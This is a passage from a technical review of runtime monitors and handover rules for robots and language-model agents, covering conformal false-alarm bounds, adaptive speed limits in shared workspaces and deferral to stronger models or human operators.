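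This argument works however good or bad the score is, but it requires exchangeability, which means that the new run could have swapped places with any of the old ones without changing the probabilities. Distribution shift breaks that assumption. The 5 per cent is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With one set of 99 runs, the true rate could easily be 3 or 7 per cent. Smaller sets make the threshold less reliable. With 20 runs, the formula picks the largest of the 20 maxima, so a single odd run is enough to set the threshold.

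The bound limits false alarms but not missed failures. A monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy it while missing about 95 per cent of failures. An alarm also does not mean that failure is 95 per cent likely, although *SAFE* (2025) and *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) both describe an alarm as declaring failure with a "nominal confidence" of 1 − α. If 10 runs in 1,000 fail and the monitor catches all 10, it will also raise about 50 false alarms among the 990 successes, so only about one alarm in six will be genuine.

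### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced the use of conformal calibration to decide when a language-model planner should call a person. In one of its examples, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and the model gives each a probability. The robot keeps every option above a calibrated cut-off. It acts if only one option remains, and otherwise asks the person to choose.

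The guarantee from Ren and colleagues limits failures instead of false alarms, because the calibration examples include the right answer for each situation. Engineers can set the cut-off so that it keeps the right option in, say, 85 per cent of new situations. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot's plan fails only when the cut-off has removed the right option. They also made the cut-off strict enough for the guarantee to hold for 99 per cent of the calibration sets they might have drawn. The method needs labelled data (400 multi-step examples took about four hours to label) and makes some strong assumptions, namely that the helper is reliable, the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and the robot can carry out the steps.

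In the kitchen tests, with a target of 85 per cent, the robot chose the right plan 87 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent without help. It asked for help in 67 per cent of trials. A simpler method, which added options until their probabilities reached a set total, had to ask in 81 per cent of trials to do equally well. In a multi-step sorting task with a target of 75 per cent, the robot asked at least once in 92 per cent of trials, so it worked without help in only 8 per cent.

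Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 as the planner, without the physical robot. It was biased towards the options labelled D and E, but the system still met its target because it asked for help 86 per cent of the time. An unreliable confidence score therefore doesn't invalidate this kind of guarantee, but it means the system must ask for help more often to meet it.

### Constant thresholds and thresholds that follow the clock

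A constant threshold doesn't account for how scores rise and fall during normal work. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) criticises fixed thresholds for this reason, and Römer and colleagues let FIPER's thresholds vary because its scores change considerably during a run and are often lowest at the start. Suppose a robot arm's score averages 0.1 while it reaches for a cup and 0.4 while it grasps it. A constant threshold must be above the normal grasping scores, so the monitor won't flag a score of 0.3 during the reach, even though that is three times the usual level.

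The alternative is a threshold for each time step. *Foresight* (2026) computes the mean score μ and a measure of its spread σ at every step of the successful runs. For each run it then finds the largest value of (score − μ)/σ, takes a high quantile *q* of these values, and sets the threshold at μ + *q*σ. In the example, if σ is 0.02 during the reach and 0.1 during the grasp, and *q* is 2, the thresholds are 0.14 and 0.60, and the monitor would catch the score of 0.3. Because *q* is based on the largest deviation in each run, the false-alarm bound applies to the whole run. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) uses the same type of band and checks only its upper edge, because low scores don't indicate failure.

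But these thresholds depend on the time since the task began, which is only a rough guide to what the robot is doing. If the arm begins to grasp early, the monitor still applies the strict threshold meant for reaching. Time-varying thresholds therefore work better for a factory arm that repeats one motion than for a household robot whose tasks vary in length.

### VLA-FAIL on real robots

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) used only constant thresholds for this reason, so its results don't show which design is better. It tested a monitor on two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The monitor raises an alarm when either of two scores is too high. The first is the Mahalanobis distance of the model's features from the training data. The second measures how much successive plans disagree. The robot plans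 a sequence of movements, carries out the first part and then plans again, so successive plans overlap. If the overlapping parts keep disagreeing, the policy probably has no stable plan. The monitor adds 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning cycle, while the rival methods needed 32 sampled plans and were too slow for real-time use.

The researchers ran each model about 80 times on each of six real tasks. They set the thresholds from 20 successful runs, aiming for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The table gives the share of failed runs that the monitor caught and the share of successful runs in which it raised a false alarm. It omits the sixth task, Cups, because the paper prints identical figures for both models, which looks like a copying error.

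| Task | X-VLA: failures caught | X-VLA: false alarms | π0.5: failures caught | π0.5: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52% | 0% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer | 96% | 7% | 69% | 33% |
| Kitchen | 100% | 14% | 89% | 12% |
| Stack T | 89% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer | 92% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

Two scores with a 5 per cent rate each could produce false alarms in up to 10 per cent of successful runs. Some of the excess is probably due to chance. Only about a tenth of X-VLA's test runs on Mixer succeeded, so the 17 per cent may be a single false alarm in six successful runs. The 33 per cent on Drawer is harder to attribute to chance, and it suggests that engineers should not put much trust in a rate calibrated on 20 runs.

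Missed failures matter more for safety than false alarms. On Blocks with X-VLA, one rival score met the conformal bound by raising no false alarms, but it also caught no failures. No score was best in every test. On Mixer with π0.5, action entropy caught 77 per cent of failures, more than twice as many as VLA-FAIL. Seligmann and colleagues add that their monitor can miss failures in which the robot behaves smoothly, for example when it confidently stops or ignores its instruction. This is the main weakness of uncertainty-based triggers, because a monitor that measures only uncertainty will leave a confident but wrong policy in charge.

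### Checking at every step

A monitor that checks continually has many chances to raise a false alarm. With a 5 per cent risk at each of 100 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99 per cent. Conformal calibration avoids this problem by using the maximum score from each run, but it needs some successful runs first. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* describes a monitor that needs no calibration runs, but it tests something different: a learned safety certificate, which is a function that assigns a number to every state. The number is at least 1 in unsafe states, and its expected value should never rise while the policy is in control.

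The method works like a gambler betting that the number will rise. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and at each step the monitor multiplies it by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in the number and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the change is known. If the certificate is correct, no betting strategy can make a profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent, the monitor raises the alarm when the money reaches 20. If every step multiplied the money by 1.2, the alarm would come at the 17th step. The bound holds however often the monitor checks and whenever it stops. In a simulated system with a valid certificate, the worst of 1,000 starting points led to alarms in 0.9 per cent of runs.

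An alarm here means that the certificate no longer fits what is happening. It doesn't quite predict failure, but it can still prevent harm. The researchers gave a robot arm faults such as reversed commands or a constant sideways push, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left its workspace. Locking the brakes at the alarm cut unsafe runs from 83 to 19 out of 180. This test used a lower alarm threshold early in each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10 to about 27 per cent. With the standard threshold, 40 runs would have been unsafe. In some runs the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before there was enough evidence to trigger an alarm.

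### Calling a larger language model

Language-model agents assign a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) they produce, so an uncertainty score takes almost no extra computation. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) used such scores to decide when a small model should hand a step to a large one. The small model first reasons and then proposes an action. If the action's uncertainty score exceeds a threshold, the large model reasons afresh and its action replaces the proposal. The small model then proposes the next action as usual.

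They compared three scores. The first is the sum of −ln *p* over the tokens of the action, so it tends to be higher for longer actions. The second, which they call perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the sum is 1.02 and the average is 0.34. The third is the average entropy at each token, which also depends on the probabilities of the tokens the model did not choose.

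The scores were a modest signal of error when computed over the action, and a weaker one when computed over the reasoning before it. In 2,411 steps that another language model had labelled right or wrong, a wrong step had higher action entropy than a right one in 71 per cent of pairs. The figure was 60 per cent for entropy over the reasoning, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

ReDAct sets its threshold to fit a budget for calls to the large model. The researchers ran the small model alone on 100 episodes and chose the threshold that would have triggered about five calls per episode. This controls cost but doesn't guarantee a limit on errors. In use, the number of calls differs slightly from the plan because each action by the large model changes the situations the small model faces next.

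On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the small model Qwen3-80B succeeded in 68.3 per cent of episodes and the large model GPT-5.2 in 78.3 per cent. Using an uncertainty score to choose when to call the large model raised success to 80.8 per cent, with the large model taking about 15 per cent of the steps. The run cost about $16, against $45 for GPT-5.2 alone. Calling the large model at random with the same budget gave 77.0 per cent, so about 70 per cent of the improvement over the small model came from having a stronger model take some of the steps, and the rest from the uncertainty score. On MiniGrid, a navigation puzzle, the pair scored 95.0 per cent with the uncertainty score and 93.0 with random calls, while GPT-5.2 alone scored 99.0.

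On ALFWorld, the small model mostly called the larger one late in an episode. Piatrashyn and colleagues say this is because the small model grows more uncertain the further it goes down a bad path. Late calls are tolerable when the larger model can still rescue the task, but they would be little use if the agent's first mistake was one it couldn't undo, such as sending an email.

### Calibrating the whole system

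Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, calibrate the deferral threshold while handovers are taking place. Their agent runs a small model on a local device (the "edge") and can call a larger one in the cloud. One threshold stops the small model's reasoning once a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, indicates that the intended action has settled. The other sends the step to the cloud if the action's perplexity is too high. The thresholds interact because long reasoning can make the small model overconfident in a poor action, which lowers the perplexity and prevents the call to the cloud.

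The designer sets a minimum success rate and a maximum share of cloud calls, then lists candidate pairs of thresholds. The full system runs on calibration tasks with each pair, so the results include the effect of every handover on later steps. A pair passes if the data give strong evidence that it meets both limits. The method picks the passing pair that uses the least reasoning. This pair meets both limits with at least 90 per cent probability, provided new tasks resemble the calibration tasks.

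Testing many pairs makes a lucky pass more likely, so the test for each one has to be stricter. In a programming benchmark with 45 pairs, the permitted 10 per cent error was divided equally among them, leaving 0.22 per cent for each. The required success rate was 69 per cent. In one calibration set of 154 problems, the chosen pair solved 123. A system with a true success rate of 69 per cent would do that well only 0.18 per cent of the time, so the pair passed. The small model alone solved 119, and it failed because such a system would do that well 1.3 per cent of the time.

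On new programming problems, the calibrated system solved 71.4 per cent, called the cloud for 35 per cent and used 422 reasoning tokens per problem. The small model alone solved 71.9 per cent with 1,183 tokens, so the cloud calls only made up for the shorter reasoning. The system did better on school arithmetic, solving 89.0 per cent against 85.2 for the small model alone, with about a tenth of the reasoning. It called the cloud for 26 per cent of these problems. With full reasoning and a calibrated threshold, the small model called it for only 8 per cent, and the success rate was 86.4 per cent. The difference in call rates fits the overconfidence explanation, although the system may have made some of the extra calls because its reasoning stopped too soon.

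If no pair passes, the small model runs alone and never defers. Farzaneh and Simeone call this default conservative because it cannot exceed the cloud budget. For safety, the default should be the opposite, because this one leaves the small model without help when the data have not shown that it is good enough.

The arithmetic results also show how much accuracy a handover rule can lose by ignoring the cloud model's errors. Of 1,300 problems, only the cloud model was right on 147, only the small model on 73, and neither on 54. Handing over only the 147 would have raised accuracy to 95.8 per cent, above the cloud model's 90.2. But the small model's perplexity may be just as high on the 73 problems where a handover would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

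## The case for thresholds and speeds that adjust to the situation

A delivery robot that must stay two metres from every pedestrian can move easily on an empty pavement but hardly at all outside a busy station. If its designers cut the margin to half a metre, it can get through the crowd, but it may also pass a lone child at that distance and at full speed, even when it has room to stay further away. Some engineers therefore want limits that change with the surroundings, and would slow an agent gradually before stopping it or handing control to a safer fallback policy.

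Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, noted that a single threshold can be too conservative in some states and too permissive in others. Their monitor stops a robot arm when a learned classifier rates several consecutive steps as unlike an expert's. The monitor raises the required number of steps if the operator judges an alarm false, and lowers it if the operator stops the arm before any alarm. This fits the trigger to the operator's tolerance for errors, but at any moment the same number applies in every state. An operator who dismisses alarms out of boredom will make the monitor steadily less sensitive.

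### Spreading a safety budget over the remaining steps

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a limit that changes at every step. The Constraint Projection Safety Shield checks each action that the learned policy proposes, as other shields do. Every action has a safety cost, which in most of the driving tests rises as the car gets closer to other vehicles. The designer sets a total budget for the trip, and the most that the next action may cost is:

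limit = (remaining budget ÷ remaining steps) × context factor

The context factor is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or when the density differs sharply from its recent average. If the proposed action's cost exceeds the limit, the shield replaces it with the available action that has the lowest predicted proximity risk.

Suppose the budget is 5 over 100 steps and the context factor is 1. The limit starts at 5/100 = 0.05. If the car has used 4 by step 50, the limit is 1/50 = 0.02. If it has used none of the budget by step 90, the limit is 5/10 = 0.5, ten times the starting value. A context factor of 0.4 in heavy traffic would reduce this to 0.2, which is still four times the starting value.

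The budget part of the limit can fall only after the shield has failed to enforce its own rule, although Tomashevskiy describes the shield as tightening when costs accumulate. This part is the remaining budget divided by the number of steps left, and a car that never exceeds that average cannot lower it. Similarly, someone with £100 for ten days who never exceeds the current daily allowance will never see it shrink. A car that kept to the rule could have accumulated a cost of at most 2.5 by step 50, so a cost of 4 means that some of the substitute actions broke the limit too. This could well happen in practice, because the shield's guarantee assumes that an action within the limit always exists, and heavy traffic may leave none.

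The loosening is harder to defend, because a near miss is just as dangerous after ninety safe steps. A budget suits harms that add up, such as radiation exposure or wear on a machine, better than it suits collisions. If every action complies, the total stays within the budget, because no step can use more than its share of what is left. (Tomashevskiy's proof requires the limits to add up to no more than the budget, but they add up to about 26 if the car uses none of the budget.) But on the last step, a single action could use the whole 5.

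### What the driving tests show

Tomashevskiy tested the shield on four simulated tasks: merging, motorway driving, crossing a junction and following a racetrack. Each task had four settings, from stable conditions to large changes in traffic density and behaviour. The same learned policy drove with and without the shield. On average, the shield cut the collision rate by 91.6 per cent, from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The reduction ranged from 84 per cent at the junction to 96 per cent on the racetrack.

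These results suggest that a shield helps a policy that often crashes, but they do not show that an adjustable limit is better than a fixed one. The main results and the appendix compare the shield only with no shield, not with one that has a constant limit or one that lacks the context factor. SafetyNet's fixed rules cut collisions by 95 per cent in a different simulation, so a constant limit might have done as well here. A fair test would tune a constant limit on the same tasks and compare how much progress each shield allows at the same collision rate.

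The appendix also contains little evidence that the shield is especially useful when conditions change. Averaged over the four tasks, the shield prevented 98 per cent of collisions in stable conditions but 88 per cent in the most changeable ones. In the most changeable merging test, the shield reduced the collision rate only from 0.0254 to 0.0198.

Some of the figures look like copying errors. For the shielded car on the racetrack, the collision rate, proximity risk and minimum distance are 0.0039, 0.0392 and 3.92 in one setting, and 0.0045, 0.0453 and 4.53 in the next. Three different quantities should not share the same leading digits, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

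### Slowing down by degrees

Stopping distances support adjusting speed independently of this experiment. A car can drive at any speed that lets it stop within the road it can see to be clear. With 50 metres of clear view, braking of 2.5 m/s² on a wet road and a half-second delay, the highest safe speed is about 14.6 m/s, or 53 km/h, by the stopping-distance formula used earlier. On a dry road with twice the braking, the highest safe speed is 20 m/s. If a parked van cuts the view to 25 metres on the wet road, it falls to 10 m/s. Halving the view reduces the safe speed by only about a third because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

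Slowing is a graded fallback. The task continues, the monitor has more time to collect evidence over each metre, and the car can recover from positions that it couldn't at full speed. A false alarm also does less harm. A car that drops from 14.6 to 10 m/s for 100 metres without good reason loses about three seconds. Under the decision rule *p* > *q* + *c*/*L*, a smaller cost *c* justifies responding at a lower risk of failure, provided the response is itself safe, which slowing in fast traffic may not be.

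A robot can also adjust its speed to how familiar its surroundings are, even if it only switches between two modes. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, built a robot that steered by a neural network in familiar surroundings and returned to a simpler, safe behaviour in novel ones. It detected novelty with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its inputs and usually does this badly when they are unlike its training data. In familiar types of environment, the robot travelled 50 per cent faster than with the safe behaviour alone. In new ones, it could collect training data at the cautious pace so that it would need the fallback less often later.

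### Robots that share a workspace with people

Factories already use graded slowing under international safety standards. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), better known as ISO/TS 15066, sets out several ways for people and industrial robots to share a workspace. In one, called speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stay far enough from a person to stop before contact. In 2025, ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing industrial robots, incorporated most of these requirements, according to its British edition, BSI's *Robotics* (2025). The distance formulas are now in an annex that anyone claiming to meet the standard must follow. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the new text links speed and separation monitoring more explicitly to functional safety, which concerns how reliably the sensors and controls work.

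Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the calculation. The required distance is the sum of:

- how far the person can move while the robot reacts and stops
- how far the robot moves while it reacts
- how far the robot moves while it stops
- how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it
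- the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot

If the person's speed isn't measured, the usual assumption is that they are walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. Suppose a robot arm moving at 1 m/s needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop. In that time the person could cover 0.64 metres, and the arm would cover 0.10 metres while reacting and 0.15 metres while stopping. Adding 0.20 metres for the last two items together gives a required distance of 1.09 metres. At half the speed, with the same braking, the arm stops in half the time and the required distance falls to 0.69 metres, so the arm can keep working while a person stands 0.8 metres away. Most of the reduction comes from the person's part of the sum, because they have less time to walk towards the arm before it stops.

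The specification lets engineers use one worst-case distance or recalculate the distance from the current speeds. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simpler design, in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at normal speed when both fields are clear, slows in proportion to how far a person has crossed the warning field, and stops when the person reaches the protective field. If the fields' outer boundaries are 1 and 3 metres from the robot, it runs at half speed when a person is 2 metres away.

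Adjusting to the situation saves a modest amount of time. Himmelsbach and colleagues cite a sorting experiment in which zones that changed size with the speeds of the robot and the worker shortened the task by 10 per cent. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, used neural networks to locate people in camera images and adjusted a robot's speed to their distance from it. This cut cycle time by up to 15 per cent compared with conventional safety equipment.

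A better forecast of the person's movement can also reduce needless stops. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, replaced the assumption of constant walking speed with a calculation that includes the person's acceleration. It predicts how close the robot and the person would come if the robot began a worst-case stop. In tests of two versions on a real robot arm, the one that mainly varied the arm's speed strayed 63 per cent less from the planned path than the other, which made larger evasive movements.

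These standards do not cover the delivery robot. ISO 10218-2 applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and where the people near the robot are working adults. It expressly leaves out service robots in public places. ISO/TS 15066 says only that its principles can be useful elsewhere. The physics is the same on a pavement, but passers-by are untrained, and a child may run at the robot faster than 1.6 m/s.

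### Rationing a person's attention

When the fallback is a person, the situation includes how much attention that person can spare. Every handover takes a fixed amount of time, however long the person then helps, because they must put down other work and find out what the robot is doing. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a calculation in which each switch of control, in either direction, takes *L* units of time and each action takes one. Ten handovers of two actions each take 20*L* + 20 units, while two handovers of ten actions each take 4*L* + 20. If *L* is 5, the totals are 120 and 40 for the same amount of help.

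An earlier method, SafeDAgger, used one threshold. The person took over when a classifier predicted that the robot's action would differ too much from the person's, and the robot resumed as soon as the predicted difference fell below the same level. LazyDAgger adds a second, stricter threshold for resuming. While the person is in control, it also compares the person's actual actions with what the robot would have done, instead of relying on the prediction. In three simulated movement tasks, LazyDAgger made an average of 60 per cent fewer switches than SafeDAgger.

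*ThriftyDAgger* (2021), a follow-up by Hoque, Balakrishna and much the same team, bases the thresholds on a limit on human attention. The designer sets the share of time steps at which the robot may call for help, say 1 per cent. The robot calls when either its novelty or its risk is too high. Novelty is measured by the disagreement among several copies of the robot's policy, and risk is one minus a learned estimate of its chance of finishing the task. Each threshold is the level that only 1 per cent of the states visited so far have exceeded. With 10,000 past states, the risk threshold lies just below the 100 highest risks. The robot resumes control only when its proposed actions are close to the person's and its risk is below the median of past states.

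Each score has its own 1 per cent allowance, so total calls can be nearly double the stated limit. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, novelty triggered calls at 1.15 per cent of steps and risk at 0.79 per cent. The table compares the methods on this task, and its last two columns count only successful runs.

| Method | Success without help (100 runs) | Success with help (20 runs) | Handovers per run | Human actions per run |
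|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger, one threshold | 24% | 85% | 4.00 | 19.5 |
| LazyDAgger, two thresholds | 48% | 55% | 1.73 | 12.6 |
| Person watches and decides | 57% | 100% | 1.15 | 17.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73% | 100% | 1.35 | 21.3 |

Each method had also trained its own robot policy, so the switching rules do not explain all the differences. Even so, LazyDAgger's result is a reason not to judge a trigger by how rarely it interrupts. Human help raised its success rate by only 7 percentage points, compared with 61 for SafeDAgger. ThriftyDAgger needed few handovers, but they were long, and it used more human actions than any other method.

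In a second test, ten people each looked after three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and the players found 33 pairs. With LazyDAgger, the robots completed 5.1 tasks and the players found 21 pairs. When people watched the robots constantly instead of playing, the robots also completed only 5.1 tasks, which suggests that a good trigger can be more useful than watching several robots continuously.

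A quota fixes how many calls the robot makes, but not how dangerous a state must be to justify one. The riskiest 1 per cent of states might be those with a failure risk above 4 per cent on quiet streets and above 30 per cent on difficult ones. If the monitor recalculates its threshold on difficult streets, the robot will carry on at a risk of 29 per cent because the quota is reserved for riskier states. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the quota could be much lower at night, when fewer operators are available, but the robot would then run greater risks when help is scarce.

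The decision rule handles scarcity better because it accounts for the operator's attention through *c*. With *q* at 0.01 and *L* at 100, raising *c* from 2 to 10 for a busy operator moves the threshold from 0.03 to 0.11, and the threshold stays there however many dangerous situations arise. A designer can also change the fallback. A robot that cannot reach an operator could wait at the kerb or slow down when its risk passes 3 per cent, and call the operator only when neither would help.

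### Whether adjustable limits can be verified

Those who favour fixed rules object that an adjustable limit is much harder to verify, because engineers must check a range of values and the sensors and models that choose among them, rather than a single value. Bricher and Müller describe their system as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system, and certifying it would require a stricter analysis of delay. They measured the longest delay that occurred while running each neural network for 300 seconds, but functional safety standards require the worst delay that could occur, including one caused by faulty hardware. If the worst delay is a tenth of a second longer than the measured one, a person walking at 1.6 m/s gets 16 centimetres closer than the calculation allowed.

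One reply is that context should only tighten a limit that engineers have already verified. The monitor calculates an adjusted limit and applies either that or the verified limit, whichever is stricter. No error in the model that assesses the situation can then permit an action that the verified limit forbids. If context makes a Simplex monitor switch to the fallback earlier than the verified rule requires, the system is still in the recoverable set, so the original proof still applies.

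Tomashevskiy's shield does not meet this condition as it stands. Its context factor can only tighten, but the budget limit it multiplies can grow tenfold. A designer could cap the budget limit at its starting value of 0.05. Then, as long as every action complied, only the context factor would adjust the shield's limit. The budget would tighten the limit only after the car had been forced to break it, which seems a sensible time to become more careful.

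Himmelsbach and colleagues instead propose loosening a limit, by letting a robot keep a shorter distance from other machines than from people and using thermal cameras to tell them apart. But they note that clothes, helmets and goggles hide much of a person's heat. If the system mistakes a well-covered worker for a machine, the robot will come too close, so engineers would have to verify how reliably it recognises people as well as whether the robot keeps the right distance. The rule that limits may only be tightened would forbid this design. That rule is stricter than ISO/TS 15066, which lets the required distance shrink when the robot is moving slowly. The ISO allowance seems reasonable, because a robot can measure its own speed far more reliably than a camera can recognise a person.

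The reply also has a drawback, as the braking car shows. Suppose the car's verified trigger distance is 50 metres, which suits a dry road, and a rain sensor extends it to 90 in rain. If the sensor fails to detect rain, the car will still hit the obstacle, because the proof never covered wet roads. Verifying the 90-metre limit instead would cover them, but would make the sensor redundant. Only loosening the limit, not tightening it, can recover the speed lost to a worst-case setting, and loosening is safe only if the measurement behind it is reliable.

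Tightening a verified limit is more useful for hazards that the proof does not cover. A delivery robot might have a verified speed limit based on its brakes and how far ahead it can see, and slow down further near a school or when its camera images look unfamiliar. If the novelty score fails to flag an unfamiliar scene, the robot still stays within the verified limit.

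## The case for switching only where it improves the outcome

Novelty scores and failure scores measure how badly things may go if the learned policy carries on, but not what the fallback policy would achieve. In Farzaneh and Simeone's arithmetic test, for instance, some handovers would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Some researchers therefore want the monitor to estimate how an override would change the outcome, and to switch only where the outcome would improve.

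### Learning to defer

This view grew out of learning to defer, a branch of machine learning that trains a classifier together with a rule for passing some cases to an expert. Chow's rule applies a fixed penalty to every case the classifier declines. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced that penalty with the expert's mistakes, so their loss counts the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors on the cases it passes on. They proved that the best rule defers when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about that case. The rule from Jitkrittum and colleagues adds a penalty for each deferral to this one.

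Suppose a classifier is 70 per cent sure of its reading of each of two chest X-rays, one sharp and one blurred. A radiologist would be right 95 per cent of the time on the sharp image and 60 per cent on the blurred one. The classifier should hand the sharp image to the radiologist and keep the blurred one, although its confidence is the same for both.

To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add one output, "defer", to the classifier's classes. On each training example, the loss rewards the network for giving probability to the correct class and, if the expert got that example right, to "defer" as well. The network defers when "defer" has the highest output. With enough data, the outputs become proportional to the classifier's and the expert's chances of being right, so this happens when the expert is more likely to be right. In one test with small photographs, they simulated an average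 human annotator who was right 95.2 per cent of the time, and supplied the annotator's answers for only about one training image in eleven. Classifier and annotator together were right 96.3 per cent of the time. A simpler system, which trained the two confidence estimates separately and compared them, reached 95.1 per cent, no better than the annotator alone.

Jitkrittum and colleagues also give a general condition under which a monitor can ignore the second model and still defer on the right cases. Ranking cases by the classifier's confidence must give the same order as ranking them by how much the second model would add. A second model that is equally reliable everywhere meets this condition. Cases that neither model can predict, for example because their labels are close to random, can break it. The classifier's confidence is low on those cases, so the monitor defers them, wasting a call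 to a second model that does no better than guessing.

### Two states with the same risk

Zhang and colleagues apply the same comparison to agents that act over many steps. They consider the expected result, including costs, of taking each available action in each state. For an override, this is its **intervention value**, and its **advantage** is that value minus the value of letting the agent continue. In the notation of the basic decision rule, the advantage is (*p* − *q*)*L* − *c*, which is positive exactly when *p* > *q* + *c*/*L*. The basic rule therefore already has the right form, provided the monitor also estimates *q* afresh in every state, since a failure score gives only *p*.

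A coding agent can be in one of two states. Success scores 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and handing over control subtracts 0.05. In state A, the agent is stuck on a bug that a stronger model would fix nine times in ten. In state B, its code depends on an outside service that is down, and the task will succeed only if the service comes back in time, which has a probability of 0.18 whichever model is in control. In both states, the agent would fail with probability 0.82 if it continued on its own.

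| Action | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| Hand over to the stronger model | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| Quit | 0 | 0 |

The advantage of a handover is 1.39 in state A and −0.05 in state B. The monitor should hand over in A and quit in B, but a monitor that has only the failure score must do the same thing in both. If the two states are equally common, handing over in both is worth 0.03 on average, quitting in both is worth nothing, and choosing correctly in each is worth 0.375. A monitor that has only the failure score therefore loses at least 0.345 on average, whatever its threshold.

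Recalibrating the score doesn't help either. Recalibration replaces each score with a more accurate probability, usually by a formula that keeps the scores in the same order. If it changes 0.82 to 0.60, it does so in both states, so any threshold still treats them the same way. When Zhang and colleagues applied a standard correction to an agent's stated confidence, its calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but decision quality was exactly the same after they had chosen new thresholds. Calibration matters when a designer computes the threshold from the losses assigned to each outcome instead of tuning it on data.

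Shaikh appears to disagree, and argues that better calibration matters more than a cleverer rule for routing questions. But his theory assumes that the stronger model has the same chance of success on every question, which is when a threshold on the weaker model's confidence loses nothing. His own data do not fit this assumption. On 257 programming problems, the stronger model solved about 96 per cent of those the weaker one got right but only 56 per cent of those it got wrong. The stronger model therefore also failed on nearly half of the weaker model's failures, as in state B.

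### Trying every action from the same state

To measure how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues needed the outcome of every action in the same state. They used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, because a program can replay its episodes to any point. They recorded runs by two small language models, replayed each run to a chosen state, and checked that the replay matched the original step by step. From that state, they separately tried letting the agent continue, handing control to a built-in expert planner, and ending the episode. The scoring was the same as in the coding example, plus a penalty of 0.01 per step. They judged a monitor by its regret, which is the best option's score minus the score of the option the monitor chose, averaged over states.

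The main experiment changed only what the monitor learned to predict. Every monitor used the same 26 measurements of the run so far, the same type of model and the same method of choosing thresholds, except that the last row of the table uses a rule that compares two predictions. The right-hand column comes from an additional set of runs, with states spread evenly over each episode.

| What the monitor learned to predict | Regret, main test | Regret, states spread over the episode |
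|---|---|---|
| Whether continuing would fail | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Value of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the expert would succeed | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Advantage of a handover | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Value of a handover | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Values of both | 0.069 | 0.095 |

The advantage does worse than the plain value of a handover because there is also an option to quit, which is best when continuing and handing over both have negative value. The advantage is only the difference between those two values, so an advantage of −0.05 could mean that both options are excellent or that both are hopeless.

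The failure score predicted failure reasonably well. But above a score of 0.7, handing over was the best action in 46 per cent of states and quitting was best in 48 per cent. The two kinds of state were mixed throughout the scale.

Some of the 0.513 regret comes from badly chosen thresholds, because each run had only 4 to 20 states for choosing them. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the best thresholds on the failure score, chosen in hindsight, would have given a regret of 0.275, still about three times that of the monitor that predicted the value of a handover. The result also depends on a capable expert. When the planner stopped after two steps, predicting only the value of a handover gave a regret of 0.316, worse than the failure label's 0.232, while predicting both values gave 0.106. A designer who does not know how good the expert is should therefore estimate both values.

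The next test used 300 new tasks on which the monitor's decisions took effect and GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, took over when called. With the monitor that used the failure score, 48 per cent of episodes were handed over and 37 per cent succeeded. With the monitor trained on the outcomes of each action, 35 per cent were handed over and 45 per cent succeeded. Handing over every time led to success in only 40 per cent of episodes, presumably because the small agent can finish some tasks on which the large one fails. But the better monitor's average score was just 0.02, against −0.01 for quitting every task after one step, so it was barely worth running under this scoring. The test also can't show how much of the benefit came from better handovers and how much from quitting at better moments.

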